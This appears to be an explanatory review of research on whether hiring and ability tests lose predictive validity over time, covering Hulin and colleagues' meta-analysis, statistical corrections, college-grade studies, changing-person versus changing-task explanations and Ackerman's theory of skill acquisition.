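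Hulin and colleagues also report that validity correlated −.80 on average with the position of the performance measurement in the sequence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three coefficients in random order will correlate more strongly than .80 with their position, in either direction, about 41 per cent of the time. The averaging method also gives extra weight to extreme values, because it converts each correlation to Fisher's z, averages, and converts back. Correlations of −.99 and −.20, for example, average −.89 this way instead of −.60.

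They then corrected the validities for changes in reliability and in the spread of performance, wherever a study gave enough information.

| Correction | Test-validity sequences they could correct | Sequences in which the fall became steeper |
|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | 15 | 7 |
| Unreliability | 31 | 25 |
| Both | 14 | 12 |

They took these counts as an answer to Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander. If unreliability and range restriction had caused the declines, correcting for them should have made the declines smaller, but it usually made them larger. In earlier meta-analyses, the same kinds of correction had mostly removed the variation in validity between jobs and organisations.

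### The law school exception

The clearest exception among the 54 sequences came from studies of how well Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores and undergraduate grades predict law school grades. Over the three years of law school, the LSAT's validity fell steadily, while the validity of undergraduate grades stayed the same or rose slightly. Both patterns were consistent across more than 20 law schools.

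Both predictors forecast the same law school grades for the same students, so if those grades had become less reliable, both validities should have fallen by the same proportion. A drop in reliability from .80 to .60, for example, would reduce each by 13 per cent. Unreliable grades therefore can't explain why only the LSAT lost validity. Hulin and colleagues also point out that a flaw in the law school grades can't easily explain why undergraduate grades kept their validity. They had no explanation, but suggested that law schools might be different.

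The result also counts against any general rule that predictions weaken with time. The validity of two predictors of the same performance changed differently over time, so a rate of decline applies only to a particular predictor and criterion. An employer that found one of its tests had lost validity could not assume that its other tests had too.

Hulin and colleagues were less impressed by the other exceptions. Three rising sequences came from a study of engineers and scientists that used papers written and patent disclosures as criteria. They suspected that these rises were partly due to differences in working circumstances, or to influences on the criteria unrelated to performance. A study of a psychomotor task (one that requires coordinated movement) found generally rising validities, but its sample was very small and its coefficients fluctuated from trial to trial. They took another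 rise more seriously because Fleishman and Rich had predicted it in a 1963 study. Fleishman and Rich expected sensitivity to one's own movements to matter more as people practised a psychomotor task, and its correlation with performance did increase. Hulin and colleagues wanted a replication before drawing conclusions from this result.

### How large was the fall?

The size of the average fall in validity depends on how it is calculated. The uncorrected fall averaged .15, but where Hulin and colleagues could correct for both unreliability and range restriction, it averaged .60. The journal abstract leads with .60. Hulin and colleagues were more careful in the technical report. They thought that one extreme sequence, with a fall of 1.21, had distorted the mean, so they also reported the median corrected fall, which was .29, and the mean without the two most extreme values (1.21 and .10), which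 was .45. They considered .45 the best summary.

A fall of 1.21 in validity is a reason to doubt the corrections. Correlations can't exceed 1, so validity would have to drop below zero, for example from .90 to −.31, and people with higher test scores would then tend to perform worse. It's much more likely that the corrections, or the line fitted to the corrected correlations, produced impossible values.

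The averages are also inconsistent. If the two discarded values were 1.21 and .10 and the other 12 sequences averaged .45, the mean of all 14 would be .48, not .60. The .60 must come from fewer sequences or unequal weights, unless it is a mistake.

The average fall of .15 before correction and the average fall of .60 after it cover different studies, so the difference between them does not show the effect of correction. None of the studies in which validity rose had reported the information needed for corrections, so they are included only in the uncorrected average. Correction alone would normally have a modest effect. If every performance measure had a reliability of only .60, correcting for it would increase the average fall from .15 to .19.

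The average also has no unit of time, because it combines experiments that lasted less than an hour with records that covered decades. Hulin and colleagues found larger falls in sequences with more measurements, so the size of the fall depends partly on how long researchers went on measuring. A fall of .15 could have happened over an afternoon of practice or over half a career, and nobody can turn it into an annual rate for a hiring test without knowing which.

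The larger figures have little relevance to hiring, because falls of .45 or .60 are only possible when a test starts with a much higher validity than most hiring tests have. The airline's interview, for example, had a corrected validity of .42. A fall of .15 would leave .27, and the interview would explain about 7 per cent of the variance in performance instead of 18. A fall of .45 would leave −.03, so the interview would predict nothing, and a fall of .60 would leave −.18.

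### Correcting with adjacent trials

The corrected figures have a more basic weakness, because the correction counted real changes in rank as measurement error. The original researchers reported reliabilities only about 10 per cent of the time, so Hulin and colleagues usually relied on correlations between adjacent trials, which also fall when ranks change.

The problem is worse when people's rankings change faster at the beginning, as they may while people are learning a new task. The early correlations are then lower than the late ones, so the formula raises the early validities more and makes the decline steeper.

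Take a test whose validity falls from .40 to .30. Early in practice, neighbouring trials correlate .60, and late in practice they correlate .85. The correction divides each validity by the square root of the corresponding correlation:

early: .40 ÷ √.60 = .52

late: .30 ÷ √.85 = .33

The table compares this with the result if performance had in fact been measured equally well throughout, with a reliability of .85.

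| | Early validity | Late validity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | .40 | .30 | .10 |
| Corrected with the true reliability of .85 | .43 | .33 | .11 |
| Corrected with adjacent-trial correlations | .52 | .33 | .19 |

The correct adjustment barely changes the fall in validity, while the adjacent-trial correction nearly doubles it. The adjacent-trial correction can also produce a decline where there was none. If the test's observed validity had stayed at .40, its corrected validity would have fallen from .52 to .43.

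The bias does not always run in this direction. Beginners may really perform more erratically than experienced people, which would make the early measurements less reliable and mean they need a larger correction. If people's rankings change faster late in the sequence, the method will understate the decline. Nobody can tell which of these happened in a given study without separate estimates of reliability. For studies that published a full correlation matrix, the quasi-simplex formula could have separated error from change in the middle trials, but only by assuming that performance followed a simplex.

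So the fact that 25 of 31 sequences became steeper is weak evidence, because dividing by any constant reliability below 1 enlarges a fall, as it did in the performance records, and the adjacent-trial method can enlarge it further. Still, the count makes it less likely that steadily worsening measurement caused the declines.

The correction for range restriction has a different flaw. Only 35 per cent of the studies reported standard deviations. For these, Hulin and colleagues calculated the average spread of performance across the trials and adjusted each validity to what it would have been with that spread. But the spread can change even when the same people are measured. If every airline agent sold 50 per cent more tickets in the second year, the standard deviation would rise from 8 tickets to 12. Multiplying everyone's sales by the same number doesn't change a correlation, so a test with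 a validity of .40 in the first year would still have a validity of .40 in the second. Adjusting both to the average standard deviation of 10 with the standard formula would give .48 for the first year and .34 for the second, so the correction itself would create a decline.

In the actual data, this correction steepened 7 of the 15 declines, so it didn't consistently make them steeper or shallower. It does add noise to the sequences that received both corrections, which produced the largest averages. The uncorrected results are a better guide because they contain no errors introduced by the corrections, although they are less precise about the true relationship between test and performance.

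### The 1992 critique

Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, argued that the meta-analysis by Hulin and colleagues had little relevance to hiring, even if its results were correct. They objected that few of its studies were field studies that paired a predictor with a criterion, that the correlations between performance at different times had little bearing on whether tests lose validity, and that its inclusion rules excluded a large amount of relevant data.

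The first point is the most damaging. It is compatible with Hulin and colleagues' statement that laboratory and field studies were both well represented, because a field study need not include both a hiring test and job performance. The records of professional baseball players contain no hiring test, and the law school data include two admission predictors but measure grades rather than performance in a job. An employer needs records of applicants' test scores alongside several years of their work, and the meta-analysis had few of these.

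A laboratory task may also exaggerate how quickly validity falls. A volunteer who has never used a pursuit rotor can go from beginner to expert in an hour, whereas many new employees have done similar work before, and most jobs keep producing unfamiliar problems. But a laboratory experiment ends before promotions, new managers or new technology can change how people rank, so it may leave out some causes of decline at work.

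The objection about performance correlations weakens the meta-analysis less. Ackerman had made much the same point about the baseball study. If we accept it and exclude the 23 performance and ability sequences, 54 test-validity sequences remain, and 44 of them show declines.

The effect of the inclusion rules is harder to judge. Hulin and colleagues required at least three correlations, which makes sense for fitting a line, since two points always lie exactly on one. But two are enough to show whether a test predicts late performance worse than early performance. If an employer had checked its test after six months and again after three years, the rule would have excluded its results, even though they were the kind of evidence the debate needed. Hulin and colleagues also excluded cross-sectional comparisons. These can show whether a test predicts performance among experienced workers, but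 they are weakened by the fact that those workers are the ones who stayed.

Peterson and colleagues describe a 1981 article in which Barrett, Phillips and Alexander reported that predictive and concurrent studies give nearly equal validities, at least for cognitive tests. If test scores predicted performance much less well as time passed, the predictive studies should have found lower validities. Guion and Cranny objected the following year that the two designs are not equivalent, conceptually or practically.

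The similarity is reassuring but doesn't settle whether validity falls over time. Predictive studies use old test scores, but the workers may still be fairly new to the job, whereas concurrent studies use fresh scores and include many experienced workers. If ageing scores reduced validity in one design and greater experience reduced it by a similar amount in the other, both would give the same result despite the decline. Differences in range restriction could also hide a decline. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would have to test applicants once and then measure their job performance repeatedly.

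College studies come closest to this design. Humphreys and several other researchers correlated admission test scores with separate grade averages for each undergraduate year, and validity declined from the first year to the fourth. Peterson and colleagues found this evidence convincing and consistent, apart from the military academy study. They thought it relevant to military recruits, who are about the same age as college students and also start with schooling. But they warned against giving it too much weight, because recruits differ from students in education and family background. The studies are better evidence of how well a test predicts success in training than of how well it predicts performance over ten years of work.

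They concluded that a test's apparent value can change considerably depending on when performance is measured. They advised employers to choose a time that matters to the organisation, such as the point at which recruits must have learned their essential tasks, rather than a time when data are easy to collect. An airline that needs agents who learn the booking system quickly can reasonably judge its interview by first-year performance. If it expects to keep recruits for ten years, it also needs to check the same interview scores against later performance.

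## Does validity fall because people change or because the work changes?

In college, validity falls mainly because the work changes. Students keep nearly the same rank order on aptitude tests for four years, yet even a newly given test predicts their late grades less well than their early ones. Results from motor-skill experiments were more mixed, because retesting people recovered part of the lost validity. Evidence about ordinary jobs is scarcer. A change in statistical method accounts for most of the apparent decline over the past fifty years in how well ability tests predict job performance.

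### What a second test should show

According to the *changing-person explanation*, training and experience change people's abilities, some people's more than others'. The task still requires the same abilities, but the old scores no longer describe the people doing it. According to the *changing-task explanation*, people's abilities stay the same but performance comes to depend on different ones, as when an airline agent comes to handle unusual fares from habit.

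The airline could compare the explanations by testing its agents again. Let w₁ be the correlation between ability and performance soon after hiring, w₂ the same correlation a few years later, and s the correlation between agents' ability at the two times. If the test measures ability perfectly, and only current ability affects performance, then

old test with early performance = w₁

old test with late performance = s × w₂

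new test with late performance = w₂

new test with early performance = s × w₁

The table shows three invented cases. In the first, s is .60 and w stays at .50. In the second, s is 1 and w falls from .50 to .30. In the third, s is .80 and w falls from .50 to .375.

| | Only people change | Only the work changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, early performance | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Old test, late performance | .30 | .30 | .30 |
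| New test, late performance | .50 | .30 | .38 |
| New test, early performance | .30 | .50 | .40 |

An airline that had only the old scores would see validity fall from .50 to .30 in every case. A new test would restore all of the lost validity if only people have changed, and none if only the work has changed. If the work has changed and people haven't, a test taken after years on the job will also "predict" the agents' first months better than it predicts their current performance (bottom row).

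A new test can also predict performance better even if ability hasn't changed. The second scores may contain less error, as with the ASVAB retests. Peterson and colleagues add that a test taken at the same time as the performance measure shares some of its errors, which raises the correlation. For example, an agent who is ill that week will do badly on both. A partial recovery in validity is therefore weaker evidence for the changing-person explanation than it looks.

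### Practice experiments

The changing-task explanation comes mainly from the psychologist Edwin Fleishman, who studied motor skills in the 1950s and 1960s. He gave people a set of ability tests and had them practise a task such as the pursuit rotor. He used factor analysis, which sorts measures that correlate with one another into a few underlying factors, to estimate which abilities mattered at each stage of practice. He concluded that the combination of abilities that mattered changed as people became more proficient.

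Hulin and colleagues report that Adams, Bechtoldt, and Alvares and Hulin all discussed flaws in this evidence. One is that scores on successive trials form a simplex, from which factor analysis extracts several factors even if the scores reflect only one attribute. A factor that becomes important only late in practice may therefore be an artifact of factor analysis.

Correlations between a test taken before practice and performance on each trial avoid this problem. In the simple model above, if only people change, the validity of an old score is s × w with w constant, so it can fall but never rise. Fleishman and Rich found that sensitivity to one's own movements predicted performance better as people practised. That is hard to explain if only people change, unless later trials were measured with less error. This result supports the changing-task explanation better than the factor analyses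 do, though it is a single result.

Two later studies tested people after training as well as before. Alvares and Hulin (1973) followed student pilots through 15 weeks of flight training, while Dunham (1974) had people practise a tracking task in an experiment lasting an hour or two. According to Hulin and colleagues, both found that the later test predicted final performance better than the earlier test did, but not as well as the earlier test had predicted initial performance. This is the pattern in the last column of the table, where the new test recovers only some of the lost validity.

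Dunham concluded that changes in people's abilities explained part of the decline and that there was no empirical evidence for changes in the task. The second conclusion is too strong. If the task changes, a new test should not recover all of the lost validity, and it didn't. This result is consistent with a changing task but doesn't prove it, because other causes, such as noisier measurement of the final trials, could also explain the remaining loss.

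The validity recovered by retesting is also ambiguous, because its interpretation depends on what "ability" means. Suppose a pilot learns to coordinate hands and feet in the aircraft and then does better on a coordination test. If ability means current skills and knowledge, as it does for Hulin and colleagues, the pilot has gained ability. If it means a more general capacity, the later test partly measured the training, and it predicts final performance better because it has become more like a sample of the task.

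Hulin and colleagues had another reason to doubt the changing-task explanation. If experienced performers rely on different abilities from beginners, some tests should predict late performance better than early performance. Psychologists have tried many kinds of tests, and nearly all predict early performance better. Hulin and colleagues therefore thought that a search for abilities that matter more in late performance was unlikely to succeed.

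The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Late performance may depend on things that no general test measures, such as task-specific habits or knowledge gained only by doing the task. Validity would then fall for almost every test, even if everyone's abilities stayed the same. Employers also tend to adopt tests that predict success in training, so the tests with the longest records are the most likely to predict early performance better than late performance.

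### Competition within a selected group

Humphreys suggested a third explanation to Hulin and colleagues, based on effort. People who work or train together know roughly how well the others are doing. Those far below average try harder, and those far above it may ease off, so everyone moves toward the group average.

If every agent's sales moved closer to the average by the same proportion, the validity of the airline's test would not change, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores. Validity falls only if effort offsets differences in ability but leaves other differences, such as luck with customers, as large as before. Suppose a test of ability has a validity of .50, so ability accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in sales. If effort halves the effect of ability on sales and the other differences stay the same, validity falls to .28.

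A new test would not help, since the agents' abilities haven't changed. The airline would have less reason to worry about the decline, though, because the agents it hired could still outsell the applicants it rejected, even if the test no longer distinguished well among those hired. But Hulin and colleagues point out that under either ability explanation, the test's value falls along with its validity.

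Competition is a plausible explanation for declines among trainee pilots, law students or the employees of one office, but it can't easily explain declines in laboratory experiments, where the volunteers seldom meet and may not know how the others are doing.

### How stable are ability scores?

The changing-person explanation requires people to change rank in ability, not just to improve. Peterson and colleagues reviewed studies that tested the same people more than once and found that cognitive ability was very stable among adults.

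| People tested | Test | Time between tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 children, results after age 8 | Individual intelligence tests | 1 year; 2 years | .90; .88 |
| About 900 adults, in three groups | General Aptitude Test Battery, cognitive parts | 1 year; 2 years; 3 years | .84; .86; .87 (medians) |
| 164 men, aged about 30 at first | Army General Classification Test | 13 years | .79 |
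| 117 men and 133 women | Intelligence tests | About 24 years | .83 (men); .77 (women) |
| 127 college freshmen | Army Alpha, a group intelligence test | 31 years; 42 years | .77; .78 |

Measurement error lowers these correlations. Intelligence tests have a reliability of about .90, so the freshmen's true ability correlated about .86 (.77 ÷ .90) with their true ability 31 years later. If their ranks had shifted at the rate estimated for schoolchildren, with a true correlation of .97 from one year to the next and no permanent component, the observed correlation would have been only about .35. Evidently adults change rank more slowly than children, or part of their standing is permanent, or both.

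Changes of this size could lower a hiring test's validity only slightly. If a cognitive test had a validity of .31 and the only change was that people's abilities shifted as much as the freshmen's did, its validity would be about .27 after three decades. The samples were small and mostly above average in ability. But such samples have a narrow range of ability, which normally lowers correlations, so scores in the general population are probably even more stable.

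Motor and perceptual abilities are less uniform. Peterson (1987) tested about 120 soldiers twice, two weeks apart, and found that simple reaction time correlated only .37 between the two days. Choice reaction time, in which people must pick the right response, correlated .56. On every test in the set, the two halves of a single sitting correlated at least .86, so the low figures can't be due mainly to erratic measurement within a sitting. People's speed relative to one another changed between the two days.

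This may explain part of the disagreement between experiments on motor skills and studies of academic work. Fleishman, Dunham and the others mostly studied tasks that depend on coordination and speed. A new test could recover some validity for these tasks because people's standing on those abilities had shifted. It should recover much less for vocabulary or mathematics, which are among the most stable abilities. Personality scores raise a separate problem because many questionnaires are less reliable than ability tests.

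### College grades

Humphreys (1968) correlated scores on the ACT, an American college admission test, with students' grades in each of eight semesters. The correlation fell steadily from .48 in the first semester to .16 in the eighth. He computed each semester's grades separately, so they did not have the overlap he later suspected in the military academy data.

This decline alone does not show whether the students or their courses had changed. But in some of the college studies that Peterson and colleagues reviewed, students also took an aptitude test in their final year, usually to apply to graduate school. The new scores showed the same decline. They correlated more strongly with first-year grades than with final-year grades, which only the changing-task explanation predicts.

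Lin and Humphreys (1977), in *Predictions of academic performance in graduate and professional school*, found a similar pattern among students who went on to graduate school. Achievement tests correlated clearly more strongly with their freshman grades than with their senior grades. But an advanced test in the student's discipline correlated more strongly with first-year graduate grades than with senior grades. Lin and Humphreys suggested that the first year in a new academic setting is more intellectually challenging than later years.

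If they are right, the validity of an ability test should recover whenever people face something new. This agrees with Ackerman's theory that general ability matters most before a task becomes automatic. But the results for the advanced test may have a simpler explanation. A physics student may take history and a language in the last year of college, while nearly all first-year graduate courses are in physics. A physics test may predict graduate grades better simply because more of the graduate courses cover the subject it tests.

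In *A Study of the Differential Impact of Curriculum on Aptitude Test Scores*, Angoff and Johnson measured how much students' standing on admission tests changes during college. They studied 22,923 students who had taken the SAT, a college admission test, and then the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) four or five years later. According to Peterson and colleagues, the correlation between SAT and GRE scores was .86 for both the verbal and the mathematical parts.

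This limits how much of the decline in Humphreys's data changes in the students could explain. Suppose the whole gap between .86 and 1 was due to real change, not measurement error. If a fresh test had predicted senior grades as well as the ACT predicted freshman grades (.48), an old score would still have predicted them at about .41 (.48 × .86). Change in the students would then account for .07 of the total fall of .32, or about a fifth. Some of the gap is certainly measurement error, so the true share is probably smaller.

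The calculation combines data from different students and different tests. It also assumes that the part of ability that changed was no more important for senior grades than the part that stayed the same. Even with a correlation of .86 between old and new scores, the old score's validity could fall much further if senior grades depended mainly on what students had gained since admission. That is unlikely, because the final-year tests would have measured those gains, yet they predicted senior grades less well than freshman grades.

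College did change students to some extent. Angoff and Johnson compared students who had the same SAT scores and found that those in heavily quantitative fields later did better on the quantitative part of the GRE. Field of study made little difference to verbal scores. But within each of eight groups, divided by field and sex, the correlations between old and new scores were extremely high. A physics student might overtake a history student in mathematics, but students mostly kept their rank within their own group.

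### Separating the age of a score from the timing of grades

Most college studies use one or two test scores per student, which makes it hard to estimate how much validity a score loses with each year. *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks* (Dahlke, Kostal, et al., 2018) had more data per student, with test scores from up to four consecutive years of high school and grades from all four years of college. A student with complete records contributed to 16 validity coefficients, one for each combination of test year and college year.

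The following invented figures show how the design works. In them, validity falls by .05 with each year of college and by .01 with each year the score ages.

| Year of high school in which student took the test | College year 1 | College year 2 | College year 3 | College year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | .47 | .41 | .35 | .29 |
| Second | .48 | .42 | .36 | .30 |
| Third | .49 | .43 | .37 | .31 |
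| Fourth | .50 | .44 | .38 | .32 |

Each column keeps the grades the same and varies only the test. In college year 1, a score from the last year of high school has a validity of .50, and a score three years older has a validity of .47, so three years of ageing lower validity by .03. Across the bottom row, validity falls from .50 to .32, but the score gets older and the college work changes at the same time.

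The diagonal from top left to bottom right separates the two explanations, because the age of the score stays the same along it. A score from the first year of high school is four years old in college year 1, a score from the second year is four years old in college year 2, and so on. Validity still falls from .47 to .32 along this diagonal, so the change in college work accounts for .15 of the .18 drop in the bottom row.

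In the real data, Dahlke and colleagues found that changes in what determined performance affected validity much more than the age of the scores did. When they held the year of the grades constant, the age of the scores was only modestly related to their validity.

The students took the tests as teenagers, when people's rank order in ability shifts more than it does in adulthood. In this respect the design favored the explanation that people change, yet older scores lost little validity. The earlier tests may also have been less reliable, in which case some of that small loss came from measurement error rather than real change.

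The students took all their tests in high school, so the comparison shows how scores age before college but not whether college changes how students rank in ability. The earlier studies with final-year tests address this gap, because students took those tests after three years of college and the scores still predicted early grades best. Each kind of study makes up for a weakness in the other, and both support the changing-task explanation.

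But "the task changed" can mean that the work came to require different abilities, or only that grades came to measure the work differently. Dahlke and colleagues examined whether grades might be misleading because their spread varied from year to year or because students chose different courses.

Course choice could lower validity considerably. Suppose everyone takes the same courses in the first year, and an admission test correlates .48 with grades. By the fourth year, the abler students have moved into subjects with stricter grading. If strictness varies by half a standard deviation of student performance, correlates .50 with the test, and is related to performance only through the test, the test's validity for grades falls to about .23, even if its correlation with actual performance is still .48. An employer would see the same effect if it gave its best agents the hardest customers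 and then compared everyone's sales.

### From college to work

It isn't clear how far the college results apply to jobs. A fourth-year student takes different courses from a first-year student, whereas an airline agent may answer much the same calls for years. The agent's work changes mostly through practice, promotion or new equipment, and may change less than a college curriculum. But many jobs begin with the kind of intensive learning that Lin and Humphreys thought made ability tests predict well.

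Peterson and colleagues describe the closest military evidence, a study by Christal (1989). Random samples of Air Force recruits retook the ASVAB on the sixth day of basic training. For four tests of technical knowledge, including electronics and car repair, the new scores generally predicted technical school grades better than the original scores did. For tests of general ability and perceptual speed, neither set of scores was consistently better.

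If the second sitting had simply measured everyone more accurately, it should have improved the general tests too. The result makes more sense if recruits kept learning about engines and circuits between the sittings while their general ability stayed the same. Peterson and colleagues considered this conclusion tentative because the study could not fully separate changes in the recruits from better measurement. Still, it suggests that employers should worry more about old scores on knowledge tests than on reasoning tests.

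### Change across decades

Work also changes over decades, and a test may become less useful even if employers always use fresh scores. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), Sackett, Demeke and colleagues combined studies from this century of cognitive ability and job performance. Across 153 samples and 40,740 people, the average observed validity was .16. It rose to .22 after they corrected for unreliable performance measures and, in predictive studies, for range restriction.

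| Estimate | Period of the data | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Twentieth century | .51 |
| Sackett and co-authors (2022) | Twentieth century | .31 |
| Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) | Twenty-first century | .22 |

Of the total drop of .29, .20 is the difference between two estimates for the last century. That part reflects the dispute over range restriction and the choice of earlier studies, so it isn't evidence of how work has changed since. At most, the remaining .09 reflects a real change between the centuries. Even then, ability doesn't necessarily matter less in every setting, because validity still varied across settings with a standard deviation of .11. If that variation is roughly normal, about one setting in five has a validity above the older average of .31.

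Uncorrected figures avoid the dispute over corrections. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites a 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs by Pearlman, Schmidt and Hunter, in which the observed validities were .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent ones, both higher than .16. Less reliable performance measures could explain the whole drop from .21 to .16 only if their reliability had fallen by about two-fifths. But the 1980 figures cover only clerical jobs, so part of the difference may come from the mix of occupations.

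Cucina and Hayes use the clerical figures to defend the older, larger correction. They argue that if predictive and concurrent studies give similar results, range restriction must be about equally severe in both. The similarity does suggest this, but the restriction could have been equally slight, so they also need evidence that the range of ability was narrow to justify a large correction. They argue that the government's employment offices tested jobseekers who represented the national workforce, which would make that workforce a sensible standard of comparison. They concede that validities may be lower for an ordinary employer choosing from its own applicants.

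Cucina and Hayes's stronger objection is that supervisors' ratings, the criterion Sackett and his co-authors mainly relied on, may miss much of what a worker knows and can do. Using data that Hunter published in 1983, they calculated that general mental ability had an average validity of .49 for predicting scores on hands-on performance tests, in which workers carry out parts of the job while someone scores them, and .27 for predicting supervisors' ratings. In a large US Army project, its validity was .63 for core technical proficiency but only .15 for a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers.

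In Hunter's data, the difference in validity between hands-on tests and ratings is .22, more than twice the .09 difference between the centuries. Like a change in grading, a moderate shift in what supervisors reward, perhaps toward helping colleagues and away from technical skill, could therefore lower validity by .09 without changing how much ability helps people do the work.

Cucina and Hayes also note that jobs have become more complex, and that ability tests usually predict performance better in complex jobs. If so, validity should have risen, and it is hard to attribute the decline to a growing number of simple jobs. A change in ratings becomes a more plausible explanation. But their evidence shows that ability once predicted hands-on performance well, not that it still does, because Hunter's data and the Army results date from 1990 or earlier. To find out, researchers would need to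 give comparable hands-on tests to people doing today's jobs.

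## Why do some ability tests keep or gain validity with experience?

An ability test keeps its validity if experienced workers still depend on the ability it measures, and gains validity if they depend on it more than beginners do. In 1988 the psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed a theory of which abilities these are. He argued mainly that general cognitive ability matters less with practice only when people can learn to do the task automatically. Laboratory experiments mostly fit the theory, but the evidence from jobs is mixed, and some contradicts it outright.

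### Three phases of learning a skill

Ackerman's (1989) report to the US Office of Naval Research, *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, starts from an older account of how people learn skills. A new airline agent learning to enter bookings, for example, first has to understand the instructions, remember the rules and try out ways of working, which takes full attention and produces many mistakes. With practice the agent settles on a routine and gets faster at it. Eventually the routine becomes automatic, and the agent can enter a booking while chatting to the customer.

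Ackerman added a claim about individual differences, which is that a different ability limits performance in each phase.

| Phase | What separates good from poor performers | Ability that matters most | How its validity changes with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working out what to do | Understanding the task and finding a method | General cognitive ability | Starts high, then falls |
| 2. Building a routine | Turning the method into quick, reliable steps | Perceptual speed | Rises, then falls |
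| 3. Automatic performance | Physical speed and accuracy | Psychomotor ability | Starts low, then rises |

*General cognitive ability* is what all mental tests have in common, and it often accounts for about half of the differences between people on a large set of tests. *Perceptual speed* is how quickly someone handles simple symbols, as in crossing out every letter "a" in a list. *Psychomotor ability* is how quickly and accurately someone moves when they know in advance which response to make, as in tapping a key as fast as possible.

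Perceptual speed matters most midway through learning a task, because beginners don't yet have a routine to speed up and experts have finished building theirs. General ability remains relevant throughout, because some people start with a better method than others and some never make the task automatic.

The sequence depends on *consistency*. A task is consistent if the same signal always requires the same response, as when a particular type of ticket always needs the same keystrokes. Handling angry customers is less consistent, because the right reply differs from call to call. People can't make a response automatic if it keeps changing, so they stay in the first phase, and general ability should predict their performance about as well after long practice as at the start.

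A task's complexity affects which phase of learning people start in. A complicated task draws heavily on general ability at first, but a very simple one hardly needs that first phase, so perceptual speed may matter most on the first trial and less after that.

Ackerman limited the theory to skills with an important motor component, such as operating simple machinery or the technical side of playing an instrument. He explicitly excluded chess and solving physics problems. Many jobs are more like these excluded tasks than like pressing keys, so applying the theory to a whole job extends it beyond the tasks it was built for.

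### Keyboard tasks and simulated air traffic

In one of Ackerman's experiments, 100 students saw two-letter codes for positions on a number pad ("MM" for middle row, middle column) and pressed the matching key as fast as they could. Over 810 trials, their average response time fell from 1,252 to 731 milliseconds. The correlation between general ability and performance started out moderate and declined, while the correlation for psychomotor ability rose. The correlation for perceptual speed only roughly followed the predicted rise and fall. It tended to drop within a block of practice and jump back after a break, which Ackerman had not expected. Perhaps the students had to relearn part of the routine after each break.

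He found a similar pattern with a much more complicated task. In a simulation he had developed with Ruth Kanfer, 65 students accepted planes from a queue, moved them between 12 holding positions and landed them on four runways. Six rules determined which planes could land where, depending on the weather, the type of plane and its remaining fuel. The students had a lot to learn, but the rules stayed the same, so the task was mostly consistent. Over three hours of practice, their average time to respond to a change in the wind fell from 16.2 to 5.1 seconds. As they practiced, reasoning ability predicted these times less and less well, and psychomotor ability predicted them better and better. Perceptual speed became a better predictor at first and then a worse one.

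Ackerman's 1992 study used TRACON, a more realistic air traffic simulation with both consistent and inconsistent components. Hambrick (1998) explains in *Ackerman (1992)* that the study's predictions came partly from research on automatic processing, which treats consistency as the main influence on how a skill develops. In TRACON, planes keep meeting in new combinations, so a controller can't handle them all with one fixed routine. Reasoning and spatial ability continued to predict performance throughout practice, as expected if much of the task never becomes automatic.

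The contrast between the simulations supports the theory, but the simulations differ in more than consistency. TRACON shows planes moving on a radar screen, while the earlier simulation had no graphics and made few spatial demands. Experiments that vary consistency within otherwise similar tasks are better evidence. In such experiments, reported in 1986, Ackerman found that general ability correlated more strongly with performance on the less consistent tasks.

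General ability can even gain validity. *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition* compared people who trained on a complex task alone with people who trained in pairs, and in both groups the correlation between cognitive ability and performance increased over the training sessions. Ackerman's original theory explains why validity might hold in such a task, but not why it would rise. The study derived the increase from an extended version of the theory in which learning phases recur.

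All these curves come from small samples. With 65 students, a correlation of .35 has a standard error of about .11, so a single point on a curve is weak evidence. Ackerman also acknowledged that there was no ready way to test the difference between two whole curves of correlations. The main reason to believe the pattern is that it recurred in different tasks with different students.

Even so, the prediction about perceptual speed is easier to satisfy than the others. Ackerman reanalysed three simple tasks from Fleishman's work and found that the correlation with perceptual speed fell throughout practice. In a later experiment with the Kanfer simulation, the correlation rose and then levelled off. He counted both results as support, because a curve that rises and then falls can look like either one if researchers observe only part of it. The other predictions, that in a consistent task general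 ability should not gain validity and psychomotor ability should not lose it, are easier to refute.

### What higher validity is worth

Practice on a consistent task usually makes people's performance more alike. Ackerman reviewed 24 short experiments and found that the standard deviation of response times fell by an average of 34 per cent. In the first experiment with the Kanfer simulation, it fell from 9.2 to 2.1 seconds. This narrowing doesn't change a test's validity by itself, but it means that the same validity corresponds to a smaller difference in performance.

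Suppose the validity of a psychomotor test for the wind task doubled from .20 to .40 (invented figures). At the start, someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the test would respond about 1.8 seconds faster than average (.20 × 9.2). At the end, they would respond about .8 seconds faster (.40 × 2.1). The test would therefore become less useful to an employer that cares about seconds of delay, even though its validity had doubled. But average response times also fell, so the advantage would grow from 11 to 16 per cent of the average. The test might become more useful to an employer that cares about how many planes a controller can handle in an hour.

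### Practising the test before scoring it

Ackerman's theory also applies to the tests themselves. A reaction-time test is a task that people learn, so a first attempt partly measures how quickly they understand it. After enough practice, the same test should measure something closer to psychomotor ability and therefore predict expert performance better.

He tried this with 86 students who practised the Kanfer simulation for four hours over three sessions. They also took several reaction-time tests in the first session and practised them in later ones. In the hardest test, which had nine possible responses, average times fell from 909 to 653 milliseconds, and scores before and after practice correlated only .57. For the three tests that required a choice between responses, scores after practice predicted late performance in the simulation better than scores before practice did.

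An employer could copy the method by letting applicants practise a test and counting only the last attempt. But the experiment doesn't establish that practice improved prediction. The practised scores came from the second or third session, closer in time to the late simulation trials. The soldiers' retests showed that people's relative reaction speed can shift within two weeks, so a more recent score might predict better even if practice didn't change what the test measured. Giving some students all their practice before the simulation began would separate the two explanations.

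### Workers with different amounts of experience

Farrell and McDaniel (2001) tested the theory in actual jobs rather than the laboratory. Their data came from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had given to workers in many occupations. The battery suited the purpose because it covers general cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor abilities. They classified the jobs as mostly consistent or mostly inconsistent, and compared the validity of each ability across levels of worker experience.

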